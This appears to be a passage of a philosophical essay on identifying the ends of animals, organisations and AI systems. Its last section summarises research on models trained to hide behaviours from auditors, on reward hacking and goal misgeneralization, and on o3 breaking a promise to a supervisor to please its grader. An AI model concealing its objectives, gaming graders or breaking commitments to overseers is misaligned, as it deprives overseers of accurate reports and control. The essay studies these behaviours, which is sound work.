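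One explanation is that people in a laboratory pay attention and can stop themselves from acting on habit. Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019 by teaching people which key to press for each of several symbols, then changing some of the keys. When people had time to think, they pressed the new key. But those who had practised for several days had formed a habit, and they often pressed the old key when they had to answer within about half a second.

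Having a choice also seems to matter. In 2011 Ulrike Klossek, Sze Yu and Dickinson let preschool children touch pictures on a screen to watch cartoon clips, and then showed them one of the clips until they were bored. Children who had chosen between two pictures during training avoided the one that led to the boring clip. Children who had trained with one picture at a time touched both equally, although they had touched each picture as often during training as the first group had. This fits Dickinson's explanation, because a child with only one picture to touch rarely finds out what happens when she doesn't touch it.

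### Does the animal believe that its action works?

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson turned these experiments into a two-part test of whether an animal acts intentionally. The *desire* criterion requires the behaviour to change when the value of the outcome changes, which devaluation experiments test. The *belief* criterion requires the behaviour to change when it stops causing the outcome.

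Hungry chicks seem to fail the belief criterion when they run to a food bowl, even though this looks like a clear case of acting for an end. In 1986, Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a "looking-glass" runway. When a chick ran towards the bowl, the bowl moved away twice as fast, and when the chick walked away, the bowl caught up with it. The chicks could have eaten by walking away from the food, but they kept chasing it. The sight of the bowl seems to draw chicks towards it whether or not running gets them fed. Rats do better with levers, because they learn to press less when food comes by itself but each press cancels the next delivery.

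Simple machines behave like the chicks. A thermostat meets something like the desire criterion, since turning the dial changes what it does. But if an electrician mistakenly connects it to a cooler, it will run the cooler when the room is too cold and keep running it as the room gets colder. Negative feedback corrects errors in the temperature but not errors about what the attached device does. The same is true of a torpedo with crossed rudder cables.

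In *Cognitive Ethology and the Intentionality of Animal Behaviour* (1995), Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected to Heyes and Dickinson's use of the chicks. An animal may believe that running to food is the way to get it, and believe it so firmly that an hour in a very strange runway doesn't change its mind. People also keep beliefs despite experience that counts against them. A gambler who blows on his dice for luck keeps doing it after he loses, and he still does it in order to win.

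This seems right about an animal that fails the belief criterion, which may have a stubborn belief or none at all. The runway can't show which. But if nothing that happened to the chick would ever change its running, calling the running intentional wouldn't help anyone predict it. Passing both criteria is much better evidence. A rat that presses less when pellets make it ill, and also when pressing stops producing pellets, is treating pressing as a means. That leaves open whether the rat is *settled* on getting the pellets, as Nora would have to be settled on her novel, unless Sinhababu is right that intending is just having a suitable desire and belief.

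### What a mink will pay

Devaluation can show that a rat is pressing for pellets, but not how much they matter to it compared with other things. Farmers and legislators need to know this because they can't provide everything an animal might like. In *Battery Hens Name Their Price* (1983), Marian Dawkins proposed borrowing a method from economics. People keep buying bread when its price rises but cut back on cake. Similarly, an experimenter can make an animal work for access to something, increase the work required, and see when it gives up.

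Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Catherine Clarebrough used this method in *Frustrations of Fur-Farmed Mink* (2001). Wild mink hunt in and around water, but farmed mink live in small wire cages. After about 70 generations in captivity, they might have lost any interest in swimming. The researchers gave each of sixteen mink a home cage with doors to seven compartments. One held a pool of water. Others held a second nest, a raised platform, a tunnel, toys to chew, and unfamiliar objects that the researchers kept changing. The last was empty, to measure how hard the mink would push just for extra space. The researchers then made the doors harder to open by adding weights of up to 1.25 kilograms, about the weight of a small mink.

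The mink valued the pool most, and pushed heavier weights to reach it than to reach the other compartments. The researchers also locked them out of some compartments for a day at a time and measured cortisol, a hormone linked to stress, in their urine. Cortisol rose about as much when the mink lost the pool as when they went without food, but it didn't rise when they lost the second nest or the empty compartment. The cortisol measure is valuable because it doesn't depend on pushing. A mink might have kept pushing the pool door out of habit, like the well-trained rat, but it is hard to see why losing a mere habit would be as stressful as hunger.

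An animal may work hard for something because it can see or smell it, but not miss it otherwise. These mink had swum in the pool and knew which door led to it, so their stress when the door was locked doesn't show that a farmed mink that has never seen a pool is frustrated without one. The farmed mink may still be frustrated if the need to swim comes from inside, but researchers would have to look for signs of that in mink that have never swum.

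How hard an animal will work for something also reflects what it wants now, which may not be good for it later. A rat will work very hard for cocaine. A cat would work hard to stay out of the vet's basket, because it can't know what the injection is for. Dawkins's hens could show how much they wanted litter to scratch in, but not how much they wanted protection against a disease they hadn't caught.

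How hard a mink works to reach a pool also depends on the alternatives. A mink with nothing else to do may push hard because the pool is the best exercise available, and it might push less if it also had a running wheel. Or it might want the pool for hunting, and lose interest once it found that the water never had any fish in it. This is Scheffler's difficulty again, because entering the water is consistent with several ends. One way to distinguish them, suggested by the test that Ward and colleagues proposed, is to give the mink exercise or fish by another route and see whether it still pushes the door.

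Each of these experiments goes beyond observation by changing one thing that should matter to the animal if it has the end in question. During training, both groups of rats pressed the same lever for the same pellets. Spoiling the pellets showed that one group was still pressing to get them and the other was not. Making ends harder to reach, as the researchers did by adding weights to the mink's doors, shows how an animal ranks ends that it pursues equally readily when they take no effort.

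Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to experiments, since somebody could insist that rats seek illness but are very bad at finding it. The experimenters make the modest assumptions that an animal wants a food less if it has been sick after eating it, and that it will not push a heavy door for nothing. They can check the first separately by offering the rat a pellet and seeing whether it eats.

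## Are an organisation's ends the ones it declares?

Organisations often put their aims in writing. Suppose the trustees of a small charity vote on Monday to open a night shelter by December, and the secretary records the decision in the minutes. On Tuesday nobody has looked at a building or hired a cook, yet it seems natural to say that the charity aims to open a shelter. If that is right, an organisation can have an end before anyone acts on it, and an outsider can discover that end without watching what people do. But organisations also adopt aims and then neglect them for years, which makes people wonder whether the aims were ever real.

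### Policies and procedures

The philosopher Peter French holds that corporations have intentions of their own. In *Corporate Moral Agency*, he bases these intentions on what he calls the corporation's internal decision structure. This includes a chart of who decides what and who answers to whom, and rules for recognising a decision as the corporation's. A decision counts as the corporation's only if people reach it by the proper procedure and it fits established corporate policy.

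French's example is three Gulf Oil executives deciding whether the company will join a uranium cartel. Suppose one votes to join because he hopes for a promotion, and another because he wants to go to lunch. If they follow the company's procedure, and joining fits its policy of protecting profits, then the company's reason for joining is to protect its profits, whatever the executives' own reasons were.

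On this account, the charity has its end from Monday evening, as long as the trustees had the authority to decide and a shelter fits the charity's policy. French was explaining what corporations had done, so he might not have gone this far. But nothing in the account seems to require that anyone act on the decision.

One objection is that if a company's charter permits only lawful acts, and the charter helps define which acts are the company's, then the company can never break the law. Bribes would be the acts of the employees who paid them, even if every sales manager paid bribes.

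French can answer that the printed rules aren't always the policy, since he separates a corporation's general policy from its public image. Courts sometimes make a similar distinction. First Reference's *Relying on breach of policy to discipline employees* describes the dismissal of Lambe, a Canadian branch manager, for acting improperly. His employer had consistently ignored breaches of its business practices, had given him raises and was considering him for a new position. The court found no just cause for the dismissal. But if a company's real policy is the one its people follow, an observer has to watch what they do to identify it, and French's account makes ends less independent of conduct.

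### When the votes don't add up

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit require more than a properly made decision for a group to count as an agent. They hold that an agent has some states that represent how things are, others that represent how it wants things to be, and the capacity to act on both. A group is an agent if its members organise it to form and act on such attitudes.

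In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit argues that a group can't always form its attitudes by adding up its members' opinions. He gives the example of three judges who must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the defendant was forced to confess.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
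| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority views are not, because most judges favour a retrial while most also reject each of the two grounds for one. The court refuses the retrial if it decides by the votes on the grounds, and grants it if it votes only on the result. So two courts whose judges hold identical opinions can reach opposite decisions.

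List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem isn't limited to majority voting. When questions are logically connected in this way, a procedure will sometimes give inconsistent or incomplete results if it accepts any consistent opinions from the members, gives every member equal weight, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

An organisation's votes on ends and means can be inconsistent in the same way. Suppose the charity's trustees vote on whether to open the shelter, whether opening it would require selling the charity's office, and whether to sell the office. Ben thinks a loan would cover the cost, and Cleo thinks the shelter is a bad idea.

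| | Open the shelter? | Is selling the office necessary? | Sell the office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No trustee is instrumentally irrational, but the minutes now record an end, a belief that a certain means is necessary, and a refusal to take it. Finlay denies that anyone can be in this state, because he thinks intending an end involves keeping track of the means. Recording votes in minutes isn't keeping track of the means, so he could say that the charity has held three votes but hasn't yet formed an intention. List and Pettit could say something similar, since nobody can act on all three votes. The trustees have to sell the office, though only Ana wants to, drop the shelter, though only Cleo opposes it, or reconsider Ben's loan.

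Opponents of group agency point out that members can also vote tactically. Suppose the trustees agree to sell the office only if a majority wants the shelter and a majority thinks it requires the sale. Cleo can then block the sale by pretending to agree with Ben about the loan. The charity will be on record as believing that a loan is enough, although two of its three trustees believe otherwise. We have to talk about Cleo to explain how this happened, but it is more useful to know that the charity has decided to look for a loan if we want to predict what the staff will do next.

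*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests empirically what the voting paradox shows. It concludes that people expect less rationality from majority voting than from individuals, and that the paradox bears on how to design institutions, not on whether groups have minds. That seems right about the paradox, because the judges' votes show that a court needs a procedure, and a court could have a good procedure without having a mind.

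### Interpreting an organisation

In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, Deborah Tollefsen (2002) applies interpretationism to organisations and argues that certain groups are literally agents. In *Interpreting Organizations*, she adds that an agent needs a rational point of view, from which it deliberates and for which it can be held responsible. For example, a clerk who refuses a refund may think the customer deserves one. If the customer complains that the shop gave refunds last week, the clerk will try to reconcile the two decisions on the shop's behalf, without giving her own opinion of either.

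On this view, the charity's minutes, budget and job advertisements are all evidence of its end. If the shelter never appears in the budget or the advertisements, a good interpreter will stop predicting that the charity will open it. A declaration therefore still counts, but for less than it does on French's account.

Critics reply that we speak of organisations only *as if* they had intentions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* answers that such talk helps explain what organisations do, which is some evidence that it is true. The article admits, however, that false theories can be useful too.

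Organisations are also less unified than people. Daniel Little's *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* (2019) contrasts the unity of one person's action with the basic disunity of an organisation's. His *Organizations as Actors* (2020) mentions conflicting priorities and principal–agent problems, in which people who act for others have interests of their own. Suppose the trustees tell their manager to find a building, and the manager, who dreads the extra work, keeps putting it off. The charity has failed to take the means to its end, but nobody need have been weak-willed about the trustees' decision, since the trustees still hold to it and the manager never shared it. This sort of failure is much easier to understand than Nora's, because the end and the reluctance belong to different people.

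### What the system does

The management consultant Stafford Beer distrusted declared aims. In 1979 he introduced the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does", often shortened to POSIWID. In a passage quoted in Quality Digest, he writes that a good observer will infer a system's purpose from its actions, and that there is no point in claiming that its purpose is to do what it consistently fails to do.

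The manufacturer of Beer's car moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that the car developed new faults before the garage could mend the old ones. A manager could have told him that the system existed to supply parts, but that would not have helped him. Beer guessed that it existed to avoid tying up money in stock, which would explain why the company put up with the delays. More generally, if people know what an arrangement produces and can change it, but leave it alone for years, its results may suit somebody.

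But Beer didn't claim to have found the system's one true purpose, only that for him, as a customer, it was a system for *not* supplying spare parts. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) calls the purposes that observers assign to a system "probably idiosyncratic". He recalls that the biggest confusion of his career was over the purpose of a health system, a question with as many answers as there were interests involved. So his slogan was partly a warning to observers about their own assumptions. Later users have made the slogan more definite. In *Systems*, Dash (2024) recommends assuming from the start that an institution's results are precisely what it was designed to produce.

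### The 2025 exchange

In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the slogan in an Astral Codex Ten post called *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*. He observes that a cancer hospital might cure only two-thirds of its patients because cancer is hard to cure, but its purpose is to cure as many as it can. The Ukrainian army's purpose is to win, not to spend years in a stalemate. Taken literally, the slogan also implies that whenever one army defeats another, the loser's purpose was to lose.

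Alexander's other objection concerns side effects. New York's buses emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, but the city runs them to carry passengers. He imagines a government department that exists to emit carbon dioxide, where people sometimes ride motorcycles along the pipes. The department and the bus system would both produce emissions and transport, and we need the word "purpose" to say how they differ.

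Many readers defended the slogan, and Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. The most popular defence was that if an organisation keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. Alexander accepts this advice but says the slogan makes one possible explanation sound like the only one.

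He also answers Beer's remark about constant failure. Iran's intelligence agency, he says, has repeatedly failed to keep Israel out of the country's nuclear programme. Someone who assumes that keeping Israel out is still the agency's purpose will expect its officers to question security staff and intercept messages, while someone who refuses to assume this will have no idea what they might do next. Similarly, if a hospital were about to raise its cure rate from 66% to 70%, nobody there would accept a plan to bring it back down.

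These replies refute the slogan as a general rule. They also show that Alexander isn't relying on declarations alone, because questioning staff and intercepting messages are things the agency *does*. It is a mistake to look only at the results, because an observer who looks at everything an organisation does, including its failed attempts, can often tell what it was trying to achieve, as Meltzoff's toddlers seemed to do with the dumbbell.

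One reader, Leah Libresco Sargeant, suggested asking whether the organisation would happily switch to producing the good result without the bad one. This is close to the test Ward and colleagues propose for individuals. The hospital would gladly stop losing patients. Alexander likes the test but asks who would make the switch. Suppose a charity helps the poor and pays its chief executive a fortune. The board, staff and donors would cut the salary if they could help as many people without it, but the chief executive would not.

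We could use French's account to answer this by looking at who has the authority to decide. If the board can cut the salary and would, paying it is not one of the charity's ends. If the chief executive controls the board, paying it may well be one, even though nobody wrote it down.

The answer also depends on what we count as one organisation. Some readers cited San Francisco, where spending on homelessness has not ended it. Alexander replied that some groups there build shelters while others oppose forcing people into them, and that each does roughly what it says. Anyone who treats these groups as a single system has to invent a purpose that none of them has.

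### A statement of purpose

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation*. Its 181 signatories committed to delivering value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. In 1997 the association had said that the paramount duty of managers and directors was to shareholders.

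Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies which person or body had approved the decision to sign the statement. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), they report that 48 replied and that only one said its board had approved it. In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), they looked at what more than a hundred of the companies did next. Most of those that updated their governance guidelines kept a commitment to put shareholders first. Most of those that received shareholder proposals about carrying out the statement replied that signing it hadn't required any changes.

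There is little sign that these companies ever adopted the end, so it would be wrong to say that they abandoned it. A chief executive can commit a company to many things without the board, but boards normally decide something as basic as whose interests the company serves. So on French's account, nearly all the companies that replied lacked the most obvious evidence of a corporate decision.

The companies also don't seem to have had the end and failed to act on it. If they had, they would resemble the charity whose manager never looks for a building, and someone would be asking why nothing had happened. Shareholders did ask, and the companies replied that they didn't need to do anything.

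That answer might have been honest. If the companies already treated everyone well, the statement only described what they were doing. But Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal, in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, found that signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often than other companies in their industries. This makes the innocent explanation harder to believe, though it isn't conclusive, because large companies may attract more inspections.

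Insincere declaration is the best of the three descriptions if we apply it to the companies rather than to their chief executives, some of whom may have meant every word. Beer's slogan would lead to much the same verdict, but it would also do so if the boards had voted for the change, rewritten their guidelines and then failed to improve anyone's wages. In that case the companies would have had the end they declared and pursued it badly.

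## How are the ends of AI systems identified?

A chatbot, like a company, will readily state its purpose, but that statement is a product of its training. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then train it further to produce replies that people or other programs rate highly. If the raters favored modest answers, the model will probably describe itself modestly, whatever it goes on to do.

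In other ways a model is much easier to investigate than Nora. Researchers can put it in the same situation a thousand times, with no memory of the earlier trials. They can retrain it and inspect the internal activity that produces its replies. They can also give a copy of the model a new belief and observe what it does, whereas Nora's friend can only wonder what Nora would do if she came to believe that nobody wanted another novel.

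### Do language models have desires and intentions?

A system's ends can be identified only if it has some. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Interpretationists hold that a model has these attitudes if its behaviour is complex enough and the attitudes are the best explanation of it. One objection is that a model only produces text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models control robots, and that a person who could act only through text could still have beliefs and desires. They also point to coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs. These agents break a request into smaller jobs, write a plan, test their work and try something else when a test fails.

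The user sets the coding agent's goal, which Goldstein and Levinstein count as a complication. It doesn't seem a serious one, because a translator who adopts her client's end still has that end. But the translator also has ends of her own, which explain why she took the job and would lead her to refuse some others. It is less clear that a model has similar ends that explain its obedience. Each session also starts without memory of earlier ones, and a model's tendencies come from several kinds of training and instruction with no clear order of priority.

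Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious objection. Murray Shanahan and others have noted that a small change in the wording of a request can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as using many different means to one end.

They suggest that each conversation may involve a different agent, so that the one playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poem another was writing yesterday. But we could test what the cat at the mousehole was waiting for by changing its circumstances, and we couldn't test an AI system's ends that way if every change produced a new agent. They also suggest that the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe in order to achieve it. That could be true, but almost any reply would please somebody, so testing this explanation requires a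 case in which pleasing one party means disappointing another.

Other philosophers think a desire must be an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein expect it to be easier to settle whether a model has such states, because researchers have complete access to its internal states. They leave the question open on both views.

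### Asking the model

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do various tasks. Explaining computer code tended to score high, and counting to a billion scored low. When the researchers asked again, the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In separate sessions, each model chose between two tasks and then had to carry out the one it chose. The researchers offered each pair twice. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. When it switched, the ratings showed no reliable difference. Higher ratings also went with better work, as judged by another model, but the correlations were only 0.33 for ratings given before the work and 0.41 for ratings given afterwards.

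The model that made the choice had no record of the ratings, so the results suggest a tendency that lasts from one conversation to the next. They don't show that the model detects this tendency in itself. People describe counting to a billion as dreadful, and a model that learned this from their writing might both rate the task low and avoid it. A model would have what Byrne calls privileged access only if it could predict its own choices better than another model could.

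In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion about self-reports. They reworded items from psychological questionnaires as claims about the advice a model gives, and also turned them into more than 2,200 situations in which a user needs advice. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. For this comparison the researchers used only situations that divided human judges, so there was no obviously sensible answer.

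Nahum and colleagues asked about a particular task that the model would later be offered, while Taubenfeld and colleagues asked about a general trait. A diner who correctly says he wants the soup may still be wrong that he is an adventurous eater. Similarly, what a model says may be some evidence about the task in front of it but very little evidence about its character.

How well a model's stated values match its choices also depends on which answers it is allowed to give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then by choosing what to do in 3,000 dilemmas. They ranked each model's values both ways and measured how well the rankings agreed. For one version of Meta's Llama, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side every time, and about 0.7 when it could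 answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions. When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. The rankings excluded neutral answers, and some models gave hardly any others, so their rankings rested on little data.

A forced choice produces an answer even if the model has no preference. On many of these questions a model may have no settled preference, so a gap between its stated preferences and its choices needn't mean that it is insincere or mistaken.

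Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking and often moved them further away. So these models mostly lacked the ability that McGeer thinks an avowal's authority depends on.

### When researchers train a model to hide something

Researchers can also change what a model says about itself while leaving the rest of its behaviour much the same. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. The models often admitted the behaviour when asked, until the researchers trained them not to. Admissions then became much rarer, though the behaviour continued.

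In one study, a language model tried to find out what each of several other models was hiding, and was allowed ten guesses. Using conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58%. This tool gave the model under investigation many varied scraps of text to continue outside the usual conversation format, where it was more likely to reveal what it was hiding. Tools for reading a model's internal activity did less well overall, though they helped with some models.

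A model may flatter users out of habit rather than to achieve an end. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tried to give a model something closer to an end. They trained it on documents describing supposed quirks of the programs that rate models' replies, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these quirks, and it also began to exploit others that it had encountered only in the documents. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine its internal activity and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

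The model's use of the other quirks is the best evidence that it had an end. Like the thirsty walker who learns about a stream, it adopted a new means, putting chocolate in its recipes because it had learned that chocolate would please the raters. Marks and colleagues could check the teams' answers because they knew what they had planted, but nobody can do this for a model that acquired its ends by accident.

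### Watching what a model chooses

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) inferred models' preferences from their choices instead of their self-reports. They gave 20 models pairs of tasks and made them start work on whichever they picked. In one experiment, each model could do either a short or a long version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, even when both kinds of task required the same amount of writing. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering, and a less certain 0.58 among nine that don't.

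In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had models choose which of two questions to answer, then rated the types of question on the scale used for chess players. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite types was usually over 600 points, so it would pick the favourite about 97% of the time. Nearly every model's favourite was a type the researchers call leisure. To create it, they told models to write whatever they liked, then composed questions that called for similar writing. Of 400 essays the models wrote this way, 84% were contemplative. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would upset the person asking. This feature lowered a question's rating by 310 points, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven.

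Some models tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second, and the researchers had to correct for this. Language models also labelled the questions, so a model that seems to avoid one feature may instead be avoiding another that often occurs with it.

Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose. The models plainly have preferences in that sense, but it is less clear that they have ends. Someone who takes soup whenever a waiter offers soup or salad may never do anything to get soup. The experimenters offered the model both tasks, so it didn't have to do anything to reach the one it preferred. The mink, by contrast, pushed open heavy doors to get to the pool. A model would be doing something comparable if it hurried through a dull job to get to an interesting one, or offered to do something else. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by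 Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to use models' preferences as incentives to make them work better and found no reliable effect. If that result holds up, models won't work to get the things they choose when offered them.

The sessions in which models had free time and some tools are better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to write programs that drew mathematical patterns, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Drawing a pattern takes several steps, and more capable models took more of them. Within a session, finishing the drawing looks like an end. But the researchers had told the model to do something with its time, and it stopped after ten turns at most, so they had little chance to see whether it would have kept drawing despite difficulties.

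### Moving the coin

Sometimes researchers can tell which end an agent has only by putting it in a situation that its training never included. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple video game called CoinRun. They trained an agent with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward. The agent started at the left of each level and got its reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right. Once it had become very good at this, the researchers put the coin somewhere else. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

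During training, "get the coin" and "go right" called for the same moves, so nobody could have told from the agent's success which it was trying to do. Even after the coin was moved, getting it was weak evidence that the agent was pursuing it. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59% of levels, but a program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%, because the coin was often in the way.

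The agent might also have been looking for the wall rather than trying to go right, since the coin had always been next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. They also examined the part of the agent that estimates how much reward to expect and guides the training of the part that chooses moves. Its estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the coin did not noticeably affect them. An observer who identified the agent's end from these estimates would have concluded that it wanted to be at the wall, and would have wrongly expected it to stop there.

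In another of their games, the agent learned to pursue a means as if it were the end. It got its reward for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

A third agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. This may not mean that it had been pursuing yellow things all along, because nothing in its training had required it to choose between colour and shape. Its end may have been no more definite than Nora's when she resolved to write a novel and hadn't thought about the plot.

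Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that moving the coin around within the last fifth of each level was enough to make an agent look for it anywhere. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked more generally whether training history predicts what an agent will pursue. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them to find one object and then another. The agents were surprisingly consistent when offered pairs of objects they had never had to choose between. Scores fitted to some of an agent's choices predicted which object it would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Features of the first object continued to attract agents after they had trained on the second. An agent's past is therefore evidence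 of its present ends, even though the agent made no commitment of the kind Nora made in January.

Language models can make the same kind of substitution. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained models on questions whose correct answer was always option A, and the models learned to pursue the position instead of the answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained in an environment that fits two goals may learn the wrong one. Even if the people marking its answers never make a mistake, it may learn to say what they would say instead of what is true.

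### Changing what a model believes

A model whose end is high marks and one whose end is to do what its developers intend will behave identically as long as doing what the developers intend earns high marks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The study tested OpenAI's o3, an older model, at several stages of a training run that included no safety training. The marks came from a *grader*, an automated process that scores a model's work.

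Convincing a model that the grader likes a certain style of code, and seeing whether it adopts that style, may not reveal whether it cares about the grader. A model that cared only about users might adopt the style too, on the assumption that the grader likes what users like. Højmark and colleagues saw this in early trials, so they gave the model two beliefs at once, that the grader wants one thing and that another party wants the opposite. They gave a second copy of the model the same beliefs with the parties swapped.

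They gave the models these beliefs by training them on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. Stating the beliefs in the request would have been less reliable, because a capable model may detect that it is being tested. One model that read about such a conflict reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on it, so the models had no example to imitate.

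In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish its task without breaking the promise. Three simple kinds of model would behave as follows:

| What the model believes | Serves the grader | Serves the developers | Keeps promises out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both want honesty | Keeps promise | Keeps promise | Keeps promise |
| Grader wants the task done, developers want honesty | Breaks promise | Keeps promise | Keeps promise |
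| Grader wants honesty, developers want the task done | Keeps promise | Breaks promise | Keeps promise |

Ordinary conduct falls in the top row, where all three look the same. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task done, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the late version was acting largely on what it thought the grader wanted, and it came to do so during training.

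The design resembles outcome devaluation, in which a rat learns, while away from the lever, that the pellets the lever delivers are now bad. Similarly, the model learns outside the task what the grader rewards, and its behaviour changes only if it connects this information to the task.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still allows other explanations. A model that aimed to serve its developers but did the opposite of what they wanted would also break its promise in the middle row and keep it in the bottom one. Højmark and colleagues' other experiments make that explanation unlikely. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU law against one another over harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use in code. As training went on, o3 increasingly sided with the grader over the other three, while its choices among those three changed much less. A model that was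 only defying its developers would have had no reason to favour the grader over users.

The researchers also tried the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party. It generally identified the right party, although the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think that model's training hadn't fully worked. The method can also miss an end, because a model may fail to recall the new belief when it matters. The documents can have side effects too. Both copies of the early o3 broke fewer promises than the original, perhaps because the documents contained so much about honesty, so the researchers compare the two copies with each other.

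Højmark and colleagues don't claim to know whether o3 wanted the grader's approval as a final end or only as a means, for instance to avoid being retrained. To help find out, researchers could change one more belief, by convincing a copy of o3 that the grader's marks no longer affect what happens to it. The copy should stop trying to please the grader if it wanted approval only to avoid retraining, and carry on if it wanted approval for its own sake. A copy that carried on might just be acting from habit, but researchers could check this by changing its beliefs about what the grader wants and seeing whether its behaviour changed to match. None of this would work on a model that recognised its new beliefs as planted, since it could then behave in whatever way it thought would hide its ends.
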